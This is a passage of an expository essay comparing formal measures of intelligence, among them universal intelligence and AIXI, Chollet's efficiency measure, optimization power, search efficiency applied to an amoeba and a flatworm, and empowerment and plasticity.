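With the original weights, the fixed policy scores 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/8 × 0 = 0.5. The learner loses a tenth of the reward to early mistakes but does well in every box, so it scores much higher, at 0.7875. The maximum is 0.875, the sum of the three weights. The fixed policy beats the random one only because its one behavior happens to work in the box with the largest weight.

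The full sum gives specialists low scores. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, plays chess extremely well, but chess has a long description and therefore a tiny weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in other environments. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple agent that records which action brought the most reward after each observation and usually repeats it. That simple agent would fail in box C, where it needs to remember its own last action, and an agent with a longer memory ranks higher still. The weights therefore rank pairs such as the amoeba and the chess program, which a comparison of their capacities left unranked. Legg and Hutter don't know where a human would rank. Much of the brain specializes in handling signals from human senses, so a person facing abstract streams of symbols might score no higher than some learning algorithms.

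AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by Hutter, achieves the highest possible score. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives simpler ones a higher probability. It updates these probabilities after each observation and takes the action with the greatest expected future reward. Other agents can earn more in some environments, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) stress in *From AGI to ASI*, but none earns more on the weighted average across environments.

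### The choice of reference machine

The last column of the table reverses the weights. The fixed policy's score falls from 0.5 to 0.125, well below the random policy's, although neither the policies nor the boxes have changed. A different reference machine could have this effect, because the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, give the example of a programming language designed for handling lists, in which environments with a list-like structure have shorter programs and therefore get more weight.

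Such changes are limited. Any program for one machine will run on another with an interpreter, a translating program of fixed length, so no description grows by more than the interpreter's length. Weights can still change greatly, because they depend exponentially on description length. A 20-bit interpreter allows a weight to change by a factor of about a million, and the reversal in the table needed only a factor of four.

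The learner's score stays the same after the reversal because it does equally well in every box. Legg and Hutter conceded that changing the reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they similarly expected that switching between two simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that there is no such guarantee if any reference machine is allowed.

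Leike and Hutter's simplest construction uses an environment in which the first action leads either to "heaven", where the reward is 1 forever, or to "hell", where it is 0 forever. They discount later rewards, so the total can't exceed 1. They give this environment a weight of 0.999 and divide all the original weights by 1,000 to fit into the remaining 0.001. Every environment keeps some weight, so the new weighting obeys the same rules as the old one. Dividing the weights by 1,000 is equivalent to adding only about ten bits to each environment's description. But now any policy that starts with the right action scores above 0.999, and any policy that starts with the wrong one scores below 0.001. An agent can recover from a wrong press in the boxes because it loses only one reward, but an agent in hell can't increase its reward, whatever it learns.

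Leike and Hutter use this construction to make the action AIXI would take first the one that leads to hell. AIXI then scores close to 0, while any agent that starts with a different action scores close to 1. A related construction can give any computable policy, even doing nothing, a nearly maximal score. The machine puts most of the weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the chosen policy and gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it.

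These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Requiring a short interpreter between the chosen machine and a standard one doesn't settle the question, because somebody still has to choose the standard. Theorists can also exploit the freedom to choose a machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) includes a lemma on designing a reference machine that comes as close as one likes to a chosen policy and environment.

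No policy scores between 0.001 and 0.999 under the weights from the heaven-and-hell construction. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, describe a continuum of intelligence that runs up to AIXI, but whether the scale has gaps depends partly on the reference machine. The formula alone is therefore not enough to conclude that intelligence varies smoothly. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice. A ranking deserves some trust if it holds on many different simple machines, and checking this requires a practical test.

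### From a definition to a test

No one can compute universal intelligence exactly, whatever the reference machine, because that would require knowing the shortest program for each environment. Proving that a program is the shortest means ruling out every shorter one. Some of those run for a very long time, and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever stop. Legg and Hutter compare their formula to the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one without any significant pattern. Nobody can check a sequence for every pattern, but a definition based on a fixed list of checks would be worse, since someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all.

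The easiest solution is to shorten the sum. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a paper on energy efficiency, uses a weighted sum over a finite list of tasks, each scored between 0 and 1. The three boxes have this form too. Anyone can calculate such a sum, but someone must choose the tasks and weights, which Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid.

Legg and Veness kept closer to the original by drawing environments at random. Their reference machine is BF, a programming language with eight symbols, to which they added an instruction for producing random values. When a computer generates programs at random, short ones turn up more often, roughly in proportion to their weights. An agent's average reward over a large sample therefore estimates its score, and there is no need to calculate description lengths. They call this estimate the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They discard any program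 that exceeds 1,000 steps in a cycle, which removes programs that would never stop but also some that are just slow.

Legg and Veness tested a random agent, an agent that tracks the average reward for each action, three versions of a standard learning algorithm, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. In runs of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked in the expected order, with the random agent last and MC-AIXI first. MC-AIXI did not rank first in shorter runs because its complex model of the world takes longer to learn. Small changes to the machine, such as a different number of symbols on its tape, made little difference to the results. This gives some support to the view that simple machines produce similar results, but all the variants were versions of BF, and Legg and Veness describe their evidence as a single data point.

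AIQ can also be negative. Rewards range from −100 to +100, and Legg and Veness run each program twice, the second time with the sign of every reward reversed. An agent that ignores its rewards, such as one that acts at random or always presses left, averages zero because it loses in one version what it gains in the other. Samuel Alexander and Marcus Hutter later extended the theory of universal intelligence to include punishments and found that, on suitably symmetric reference machines, every agent that ignores rewards has a universal intelligence of zero.

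An agent can score far below zero only by seeking out punishment, which takes as much skill as avoiding it. A very negative score is therefore a sign of competence at minimizing reward. Leike and Hutter describe a version of AIXI that minimizes reward as expertly as AIXI maximizes it, and it has the lowest possible score. A rock would score about zero, though zero on this scale may not mean a complete absence of intelligence.

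José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed another practical version in 2010, the anytime intelligence test. According to *An architecture for the evaluation of intelligent systems* (2011), such a test should estimate a subject's level quickly and improve the estimate the longer it runs. The aim was to place apes, people and machines on one scale. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (Insa Cabrera, 2011) compared people with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of expected rewards, to check whether the scores matched the real difference between them. Legg and Veness report that humans did no better than Q-learning in this line of work. The environments had between three and nine states with random connections between them, and Legg and Veness suspect that such patterns suit algorithms better than people. If so, the prototype left out most of what makes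 people more capable than Q-learning, and a test that covers only simple abstract environments may miss much of a subject's intelligence even if it is impartial between species.

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, has since given up on a neutral reference machine and uses a language model instead. Each item in his test is a sequence to continue, such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro". The rule "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" would be long and obscure in a programming language like BF, but it is short for a model trained on human writing. An item's difficulty is the number of bits needed to state the rule plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model needs to apply it. A rule takes fewer bits to state when the model assigns its wording a higher probability. If stating the rule takes 40 bits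 and applying it takes 1,024 tokens, the difficulty is 50 bits.

The test includes an item only if all the simplest rules that fit the sequence give the same next letter. The sequence a, b, b, c, c is excluded because the next letter could be c, if each letter appears once more often than the one before, or d, if every letter after a appears twice. This requirement also makes the test less sensitive to the reference machine. In a trial with twelve language models, performance fell as the calculated difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79. A fairly small model can therefore calibrate questions that stronger models can't yet answer. But the test consists of fixed sequences, so it can't show whether a system explores well or recovers from its mistakes. Its scale also has human culture built into it.

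### Success bought with prior knowledge

The AI researcher François Chollet raised a different objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can raise it as far as they like by building in knowledge or supplying vast amounts of training data. A designer who knew about the three boxes could write a program that checked for each in turn and collected, say, 0.97 of the reward in every box. It would score about 0.85 and beat the learner, but the extra points would reflect the designer's knowledge. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. Roughly, a system is more intelligent if it gains more skill at tasks that demand generalization, relative to the knowledge and experience it started with.

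In practice, a high universal intelligence score must come from learning, since nobody could prepare a system for all computable environments, but in principle it could come from memorization. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent could do well by memorizing what AIXI would do for a large enough number of steps, because later rewards count for very little. The table of answers would be absurdly large, but its score could come as close to AIXI's as one likes. Legg and Hutter accept this and would call such a table intelligent.

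Their formula does reward learning from few observations, because an agent that learns this way wastes fewer cycles on mistakes. But they choose not to count efficient use of computing resources. They argue that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. Chollet's point is about efficient use of knowledge and experience, where the intuition that efficiency matters is stronger. People tend to think a student is brighter for working out a proof than for memorizing it.

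Prior knowledge is also valuable. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which would start out knowing nothing about roads. Google's self-driving car would drive far better, though it would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. Genewein and colleagues conclude that AIXI is a learning algorithm and should be compared with another learning algorithm. A fair comparison with a trained language model would therefore require giving AIXI the same training data first. This supports much of Chollet's point, since comparing scores then depends on what each system already knew.

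Chollet's own measure has proved hard to apply. He also created ARC, a series of puzzle tests meant to reward learning new rules. Hernández-Orallo objects that ARC doesn't actually use Chollet's formulas, that people designed most of the puzzles by hand and set their difficulty by human performance, and that AI systems have already saturated several versions. The measure also has a problem in principle, because dividing by prior knowledge requires measuring it, and if that measurement is a description length, it again depends on a reference machine.

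Asking whether a child is as intelligent as an adult can mean comparing how quickly each becomes capable or how capable each is already. Chollet's measure concerns the first, while universal intelligence mixes the two. Universal intelligence is probably more useful for predicting what a system will do next week. Chollet's measure is the better idea for judging how a system would cope with something new to both it and its designers, though nobody yet has a satisfactory way to calculate it.

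### An agent outside its environment

Both the formula and the tests based on it assume that the agent and its environment exchange only signals. The learner presses different buttons as its history grows, but its policy, the rule for choosing each press from that history, is fixed from the first cycle. Neither the learner's actions nor anything in the box can improve, damage or replace that rule. Even death appears only as an environment that stops producing signals, which is one interpretation Leike and Hutter offer for a detail of their mathematics.

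The limit is clearest in AIXI, which considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so none of those environments can contain it. As Genewein and colleagues note, AIXI therefore can't treat itself as part of its environment or allow for another AIXI there. Some newer versions of the theory, including the one in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, place the agent inside the environment it reasons about.

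Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that the definition takes a system's boundary and goal as given. In living things the boundary has to form first, and goals often develop gradually as the system interacts with its surroundings. They think these processes may themselves be intelligent. That may stretch the word too far, but their objection to the formula is fair, because the formula would still score a student who switched from piano to gardening by success at the piano.

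## Scoring a system by how far it beats blind search

Universal intelligence needs a weight for every possible environment, and researchers don't agree on the weights. Another approach avoids this by taking one problem at a time and comparing how well a system does with how well blind chance would do. Two researchers have applied it to an amoeba and a flatworm. But the score can change enormously depending on how researchers describe blind chance.

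### Optimization power

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a simple version. It starts from a list of possible outcomes, ranked by how much the system prefers them. The assessor counts the outcomes at least as good as the one the system achieved and divides by the number of all outcomes. This share is the chance that a random pick would have done as well. Optimization power is the negative base-2 logarithm of the share:

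OP = −log₂(outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

Each extra bit halves the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one the system achieves. If there are 1,024 possible outcomes and the system achieves the best one, that share is 1/1,024 and the score is 10 bits. The second-best outcome scores 9 bits, because two outcomes are at least as good, and an outcome halfway down the ranking scores 1 bit.

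Counting outcomes treats them all as equally likely, which they rarely are. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of such measures, starts from a default distribution, the probability of each outcome if the system does nothing. A score of 2 bits means the default chance of doing this well was one in four. If a river's current carries nearly everything to one bank, a log that drifts there scores close to zero, however many other places it could have reached.

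A single outcome can't separate skill from luck. Someone who wins a lottery at odds of one in ten million scores 23 bits. The review therefore scores an action by its average over all the outcomes it might lead to, which gives a randomly chosen ticket almost nothing. A system that picks one of the 1,024 outcomes at random still averages about 1.4 bits, because bad results score close to zero but never below it.

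The score also depends on how we rank the outcomes. Any sequence of 30 coin flips scores 30 bits if we assume that a mind wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky proposes ascribing a goal only when doing so makes future events easier to predict, and by enough to justify the added assumption.

Even with a fixed goal, the score depends on how many worse outcomes were possible. Suppose a program has to print the smallest whole number it can, so it prints 0. If the printer has room for ten digits, the program scores 33 bits. It scores 66 on a printer with room for twenty, even though the task is no harder.

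Optimization power also leaves out effort. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that the formula doesn't include the number of attempts. A program that tries every possibility in turn will eventually find the best one and get the highest score, even if it takes a million years. Yudkowsky distinguished raw optimization power from intelligence, which he defined as "efficient cross-domain optimization". *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* quotes an earlier definition by the computer scientists Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum that also includes speed. They defined intelligence as the power to "rapidly find an adequate solution" in what looks like an immense search space.

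### Search efficiency

Chis-Ciure and Levin base their measure on the time or other resources a system uses to complete a task. They first describe the task as a problem space, an idea Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed to study human problem-solving. Chis-Ciure and Levin's version has five parts, which a combination lock with 1,000 settings can illustrate. The states are the settings, one of which opens the lock. The operators are the moves between states, here dialling a new setting, and each move uses some resource, say ten seconds of time. The constraints exclude impossible moves, such as pulling the lock open while it is locked. The evaluation ranks the states, here as open or shut. The horizon is the number of moves ahead that the system takes into account.

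Search efficiency, K, compares two average costs of reaching the goal:

K = log₁₀(τ_blind ÷ τ_agent)

Here τ_blind is the effort a search takes when every move is random, and τ_agent is the effort it takes when the system uses its own method. A thief who tries combinations at random, without remembering earlier attempts, needs 1,000 tries on average. A thief who can hear a click when each dial is right might need 10, which gives K = log₁₀(1,000/10) = 2. Each increase of 1 in K means a tenfold reduction in effort. A K of zero means the system does no better than chance, and a negative K means it does worse.

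A third thief who works through the settings in order needs about 500 tries on average, so K is only 0.3. Exhaustive search scores very low on search efficiency, though it gets full marks for optimization power. The lock's owner, who knows the code, needs one try and gets a K of 3, the highest possible for this lock. K is not adjusted for prior knowledge, so Chollet's objection to scores that reward built-in knowledge applies here too.

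The effort of a search can be measured in seconds, units of energy or molecules of a cell's fuel. Chis-Ciure and Levin show that K can be added across the independent stages of a search, provided that the savings multiply. They don't multiply when a thief opens two locks one after the other. If each lock takes 10 tries instead of 1,000, the two together take 20 instead of 2,000, so K for the whole job is 2, the same as for each lock, rather than the 4 that adding would give.

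Most importantly, the random searcher used for the blind search must have the same moves available as the system, and each move must use the same resources for both. Chis-Ciure and Levin warn that K is "only as good as the null model", meaning this searcher. An unfair handicap on the searcher will make K overestimate the system's intelligence.

The fair comparison is not always clear. A rock rolls to the bottom of a hill much faster than it would get there by moving at random across the slope. Its K is well above zero if its downhill motion counts as its own method of search, but zero if gravity counts as a constraint, because the random searcher then has to roll downhill too. The second description is more sensible, but the formula allows either.

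### An amoeba on the way to food

Chis-Ciure and Levin's first biological example is *Dictyostelium discoideum*, an amoeba that can follow a chemical signal to food. The cell has to travel 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length. For the blind search, they use the measured rate at which wandering amoebae spread out, 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute. The time to wander a distance L at a spreading rate D is roughly L²/D. At the faster rate this is 100²/40 = 250 minutes, or 15,000 seconds, and at the slower rate it is about 20,000 seconds. They estimate that an amoeba following the signal makes the trip in about 100 seconds. The blind search therefore takes about 150 to 200 times as long, so K is between log₁₀(150) and log₁₀(200), or about 2.2 to 2.3.

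Chis-Ciure and Levin point out that a common alternative formula for the blind search, L²/2D, halves the blind time but lowers K by only 0.3. Both formulas describe how long an amoeba takes to wander a distance L in any direction. Finding one particular patch of food would take longer, so K could be higher than they estimate.

The 100-second figure is more doubtful, because it implies a speed of 60 micrometres a minute. Chis-Ciure and Levin also describe an amoeba as pushing out a projection of about 3 micrometres every 15 seconds. At that rate the trip would take around 500 seconds, and K would be about 1.5. In *Persistent Cell Motion in the Absence of External Signals*, Li, Nørrelykke and Cox (2008) measured an average speed of 7 micrometres a minute. At that speed the trip takes about 860 seconds, and K is about 1.3. Their amoebae had no signal to follow, and a cell that did might crawl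 faster, but it would have to go almost nine times as fast to make the trip in 100 seconds.

Li and colleagues studied how amoebae search with nothing to guide them. They put single cells on a surface without food, about a thousand cell diameters apart, and recorded their positions every ten seconds for eight to ten hours. The cells turned every minute or two but kept roughly the same heading for about nine minutes. After a left turn, the next turn was about twice as likely to be right as left, so the cells zigzagged forward instead of going in circles. In simulations with randomly scattered targets, cells that moved this way found targets 1.6 to 2.4 times as fast as a random walk, and about half as fast as a searcher moving in a straight line.

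If we treat that advantage as a saving in effort, K is 0.2 to 0.4. The same species therefore gets a K of about 0.3 without a chemical signal and between 1.3 and 2.3 with one. Following a signal takes sensors and a way of turning toward the source, so the difference is partly due to the amoeba, but it also depends on there being a signal to follow.

The two results also use different blind searches. Li and colleagues compared the amoeba with a walker that has no memory of its last turn. Chis-Ciure and Levin took their spreading rate from real amoebae, so their baseline is an amoeba that can't sense the signal but probably still zigzags.

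### A flatworm in barium

The second example produces a much larger number. In *Regenerative Adaptation to Electrochemical Perturbation in Planaria*, Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues (2019) studied how flatworms adapt to barium chloride, which blocks the channels that carry potassium through cell membranes. As Chis-Ciure and Levin describe the experiment, about 83% of the worms lost their heads within three days, and by day 37 they had grown new heads that tolerated barium. Worms that spent 30 days back in fresh water lost their tolerance, so the adaptation wasn't a permanent genetic change. The activity of about 2,700 genes, or 2% of those examined, differed in the new heads.

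Chis-Ciure and Levin imagine a worm that searches blindly for the right changes, where tolerance requires changing just ten of the 2,700 genes. There are 5.6 × 10²⁷ possible sets of ten. A worm fragment has around 100,000 stem cells, each trying a new set every 30 hours, so trying every set once would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The real worms took 37 days, or 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, so K = log₁₀(6 × 10²⁷ ÷ 3.2 × 10⁶), which is about 21.

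Chis-Ciure and Levin call this estimate conservative because tolerance probably involves more than ten genes, and more genes would mean more combinations. But the calculation assumes that only one combination works, and nobody knows how many do. If one in a billion works, a blind search needs a billion tries on average. With 100,000 cells searching at once, this takes 10,000 rounds of 30 hours, or 1.1 × 10⁹ seconds, and K = log₁₀(1.1 × 10⁹ ÷ 3.2 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.5. They don't consider this possibility, which would remove almost all of the difference in K between the flatworm and the amoeba.

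The number of candidate genes is also uncertain. *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor* (Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin, 2026) repeated the barium treatment but analysed twelve worms individually instead of pooling them, as the earlier study had. Only 132 of 39,721 genes differed in activity between treated and untreated worms. There are about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose ten genes from 132, which lowers K to about 8.

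The table starts with Chis-Ciure and Levin's estimate, then repeats their calculation with other assumptions. The real worm takes 37 days in every row.

| Assumption | Tries a blind search needs | Time for a blind search | K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One set of ten works, out of 2,700 genes | 5.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.9 × 10²⁰ years | 21 |
| One set of ten works, out of 132 genes | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 11 million years | 8 |
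| One set in a billion works | 10⁹ | 34 years | 2.5 |
| One set in 3 million works | 3 × 10⁶ | 37 days | 0 |

Kapsetaki and colleagues also found a clue to how many solutions there are. Ten of the twelve worms settled into one pattern of gene activity and the other two into a second, though they caution that two worms are too few to establish a separate pattern. We would expect this if only a few combinations work, in which case K should be high. But an inherited response to disturbed ion levels could also lead the worms to the same result, even if many others were possible. In that case evolution did most of the searching, which the 37 days don't include. Yudkowsky similarly distinguishes the work Deep Blue's programmers did once from the program's search for good moves in every game.

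Another problem is that the blind worm gets no feedback until all ten changes are right. Suppose instead that each right change helps a little by itself, and that successful changes can spread from cell to cell. The 100,000 stem cells could then test all 2,700 single changes in one round and keep one that helped. Ten rounds would take less than two weeks. A worm could do this without foresight or any understanding of barium, yet its K would be about 22, slightly higher than the real worm's.

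Chis-Ciure and Levin anticipate the objection that organisms obviously outperform blind search. They reply that K turns this truism into a number that experiments could refute. That is a good reason to calculate K when the inputs are known. But for the flatworm, the most important input is a guess, and even a reliable value of 21 would not distinguish a sophisticated search from a very simple one.

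Their calculations also make little use of the problem spaces they describe. The amoeba's problem space has about 500 patches of membrane as its states, but its K depends only on a distance, a spreading rate and a travel time. The flatworm's states are arrangements of cells and voltages, but the blind search runs through sets of genes. This makes it hard to check whether the organism and the random searcher face the same problem, as the definition requires.

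### Why worms don't outrank people

The problem limits how high K can go, so the published values of 21 for the flatworm and about 2 for the amoeba don't show that flatworms are more intelligent than amoebae. A person who looks for a set of keys in 100 equally likely places can't score above 2 if each look takes the same effort. The same person scores 28 by copying out a 20-letter phrase at the first attempt, because there are about 2 × 10²⁸ ways to type 20 letters. The person didn't become more intelligent between the two tasks, and copying a phrase is not a greater achievement than adapting to a poison.

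Dividing by the effort of a blind search doesn't correct for the difficulty of the task, because a larger space makes the blind search longer without necessarily making the task harder for the system. Chis-Ciure and Levin hold that it does, and that amoebae, flatworms and vertebrate brains can therefore share one axis. Their claim that K is always relative to a problem space is closer to the truth. In their example of a circuit with 10,000 neurons and a million synapses, a random search could vary the strengths of the synapses, the firing rates of the neurons or whole sequences of spikes, and each choice would give a different K.

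Two systems with the same problem can be compared fairly, but then the blind search drops out. The difference between their scores is

K₁ − K₂ = log₁₀(τ₂ ÷ τ₁)

which contains only the costs of the two systems. If one amoeba reaches the food in 100 seconds and another takes 200, they differ by 0.3 whatever a random walker would do. A stopwatch would give the same ranking. What K adds is a zero point, so it can show whether a system does better than chance at all. That is valuable when the system is a piece of tissue and it isn't obvious that it is solving anything.

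A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that finding the right default distribution is the entire problem. Getting a taco is easier in Berkeley than in a desert, so the default chance of having one must be higher in Berkeley. But working out those chances for every situation is already most of the work of measuring how hard things are.

One alternative is to replace chance with a more informative baseline, such as human performance. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the latest of the ARC tests, puts AI systems into unfamiliar game-like environments and compares the number of actions they need to solve each one with the number people need. A system beats the test if, averaged over all the private environments, it is at least as efficient as people seeing them for the first time. Having many useless moves available doesn't inflate the score, since people ignore most of them too. The disadvantage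 is that human ability becomes the unit, which would make little sense for an amoeba. Chis-Ciure and Levin chose chance because it favours no species.

The evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg, in *A Theory of Intelligences*, builds difficulty into the measure. He defines a goal's difficulty as its complexity relative to ability, either the system's own or that of a benchmark group. Copying a phrase would then be easy for a literate adult and would earn little credit. This matches ordinary judgments better than K does, but the assessor must estimate ability before calculating a score, and ability is a large part of what people want to learn from an intelligence score.

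### The size of a system's goals

Levin has also proposed comparing systems by the size of their goals. Chis-Ciure and Levin define a system's "cognitive light cone" as the scale of the goals it can reliably achieve despite obstacles in its surroundings and disturbances to its own parts. The name comes from physics, where an event's light cone contains everything that could affect the event or be affected by it, given that nothing travels faster than light.

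The light cone gives a more plausible ranking than K does. The amoeba's trip to its food covers a tenth of a millimetre and takes minutes. The flatworm restores a body about a centimetre long over several weeks. A person can plant an orchard and tend it for decades. The chess program finds good moves with far less search than random play would need, but its light cone is small because its goals never extend beyond the current game. A system can therefore be very efficient and have small goals, or the reverse.

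*Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) uses the light cone to describe how intelligence grew. Single cells mainly solved chemical and metabolic problems. When cells joined into larger groups, the groups could also solve anatomical problems, such as building an organ of the right shape. Each expansion was the starting point for the next, a process the paper calls an "intelligence ratchet". The paper therefore treats the ability to take on new kinds of problem as part of intelligence. K can't measure this ability directly, because an assessor has to fix the problem space before calculating K.

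Nobody has a formula that combines the distance, duration and complexity of a goal into one number. Chis-Ciure and Levin do estimate horizons of about one step for the amoeba and 22,000 for the flatworm, and they describe the difference as an expansion in predictive depth. But they derive these numbers from delays, and a process that takes a long time doesn't necessarily involve looking far ahead. The amoeba's delay is the third of a second that the chemical signal takes to diffuse across the cell, and the flatworm's is a six-hour phase in the division of its stem cells.

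The size of a cognitive light cone can mislead in other ways too. An oak reliably grows to 20 metres or more over a century and can replace branches that it loses in storms. Few of a dog's goals extend as far in space or time, so on a literal reading of the definition the oak has the larger cone.

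## Measuring how much a system can change its surroundings

Unlike universal intelligence and search efficiency, which measure success at a goal, empowerment can be measured without specifying one. It is the largest amount of information, in bits, that a system's actions can carry into what the system later observes. A highly empowered system can bring about many different results and tell them apart. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed empowerment as a general motive for animals and robots in *Empowerment*, and summed it up as "everything else being equal, keep your options open". The working definition of intelligence includes acting on one's surroundings, which makes empowerment a possible measure of it, though a stronger body can raise a system's empowerment and better choices often make no difference to it.

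### Actions as messages

The idea of empowerment comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which a sender chooses a message, a channel carries it, perhaps with errors, and a receiver gets the result. Here, the messages are actions, the channel is the world, and the receiver is the same system at a later time. If the system's later observations would let us work out which action it took, the action made a difference that the system can perceive.

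Mutual information puts a number on this:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here A is the action and S is the later observation. H(S) is the entropy of the observation, or how uncertain it is before we learn the action, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The result depends on how often the system uses each action, since a system that always does the same thing sends no information. Empowerment is the highest value that any mix of actions can achieve:

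Empowerment = max I(A; S), over all probability distributions of A

If every action has one definite result, knowing the action leaves no uncertainty about the observation, so H(S | A) is zero. H(S) is highest when all reachable observations are equally likely. The formula then reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of observations the system can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in a review also called *Empowerment*.

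Consider a robot on a square grid that can see its own position. At each step it can stay put or try to move one cell up, down, left or right. If a wall blocks the move, it stays where it is.

| Where the robot starts | Steps | Cells it can reach | Empowerment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open floor | 1 | 5 | log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits |
| Corner | 1 | 3 | log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits |
| Sealed cell | 1 | 1 | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |
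| Open floor | 2 | 13 | log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits |
| Corner | 2 | 6 | log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits |

The corner shows why the definition needs a maximum. Two of the five actions push the robot against a wall, so if it used all five equally often, it would stay put 60% of the time and send only 1.37 bits. It can send the maximum of 1.58 bits by making the three possible results equally likely. The two-step case shows why counting actions isn't enough. The 25 sequences of two actions lead to only 13 cells, because some sequences have the same result. For example, moving left and then right leaves the robot in the same cell as staying put twice.

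Errors lower empowerment. A lever that always turns a lamp on or off as intended gives 1 bit of empowerment. If it does the opposite one time in ten, it gives 0.53 bits, and if it does the opposite half the time, it gives none.

An effect that the system can't perceive doesn't count either. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), by the same three researchers, adds a box to the grid. On an empty grid, the robot can reach 61 cells in five steps, which gives it an empowerment of 5.93 bits. Beside a box that it can push, its empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because it can also control where the box ends up. If the robot can't see the box, the figure falls back to 5.93 bits. By this standard, an author whose readers never write back has no influence over them. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) allows an assessor to use the full state of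 the environment, including the readers, instead of the system's observations, but that information is rarely available outside a simulation.

### Plasticity

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent must be open to influence as well as able to exert it. A music box can fill a room with sound, but nothing that happens in the room changes its tune. The paper calls openness to influence "plasticity" and defines it as the amount of information that flows from a system's observations to its actions.

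Mutual information can't measure such a flow because it has no direction. If two dancers move in step, it is the same whichever of them leads. Abel and colleagues therefore build on directed information, which the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990. For a system that acts first and then observes at each step, the directed information from observations O to actions A is

I(O → A) = I(O₁; A₂ | A₁) + I(O₁, O₂; A₃ | A₁, A₂) + …

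Each term measures how much the observations so far reveal about the next action, beyond what the earlier actions reveal. Abel and colleagues extend the formula to any two windows of time, such as the observations of one hour and the actions of the next. Plasticity is the highest value of this flow from observations to actions over a chosen set of environments, and empowerment is the highest value of the opposite flow over a chosen set of agents. If each set has only one member, the two quantities are the actual flows between that agent and that environment. We can call these realized plasticity and realized empowerment, as opposed to potential ones.

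For any such pair, the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. The proof is short because the environment receives the agent's actions and produces the agent's observations, so the two sides have the same form, and influence in either direction is both the empowerment of one side and the plasticity of the other. When Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's influence on Bob's bets is the same quantity as Bob's openness to influence by Alice. An agent therefore has no empowerment in an environment that does not respond to its actions, however capable the agent is.

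Under this definition, an agent's realized plasticity is always zero in a deterministic environment, where its past actions fix everything it observes. For example, the learner that tried out buttons in three boxes has no plasticity in any of them, although it plainly learns, because each box gives a fixed response to any series of presses. If the box is chosen at random, the learner's plasticity becomes positive, because its actions no longer fix everything it observes. Abel and colleagues accept this result and suggest that a variant based on the agent's memory or beliefs, instead of its actions, could avoid it.

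### How plasticity and empowerment limit each other

Abel and colleagues also prove that there is a tension between the two quantities. Take any one agent in any one environment, one window of time for its actions and one for its observations, and use the same two windows for both quantities. Then

realized empowerment + realized plasticity ≤ m

m = min(n_O × log₂|O|, n_A × log₂|A|)

Here |O| and |A| are the numbers of possible observations and actions at each step, and n_O and n_A are the numbers of steps in the two windows. Abel and colleagues write the length of a window as its last step minus its first, but their windows include both of those steps, so the formula only works if we count the steps. With two possible observations, two possible actions and windows of ten steps, m is 10 bits. If 7 bits flow from observations to actions, at most 3 can flow from actions to observations.

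The limit holds because the two flows add up to the information that the actions and observations share, given what happened before the windows began. This shared information can't exceed the information in either the actions or the observations. An agent that copies each random signal from its environment can reach the limit, with a plasticity of m and no empowerment. The proof that it can do so assumes that there are at least as many possible observations as actions, and that the observation window is at least as long as the action window and starts no later. Swapping the roles of agent and environment gives an empowerment of m and no plasticity.

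Abel and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and the light switches at random, so the mouse can learn the most from watching it. In the rightmost room, the mouse fully controls the light and learns nothing new from it. In the rooms between, the mouse has partial control of the light and can still learn something by watching it.

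Plasticity and empowerment don't always conflict. A system well below the upper limit m can gain both at once, and a system can watch during one period and act during another. The theorem also doesn't restrict potential empowerment. For example, someone taking dictation has little realized empowerment, because the speaker determines almost everything they write, but they could put down the pen at any time.

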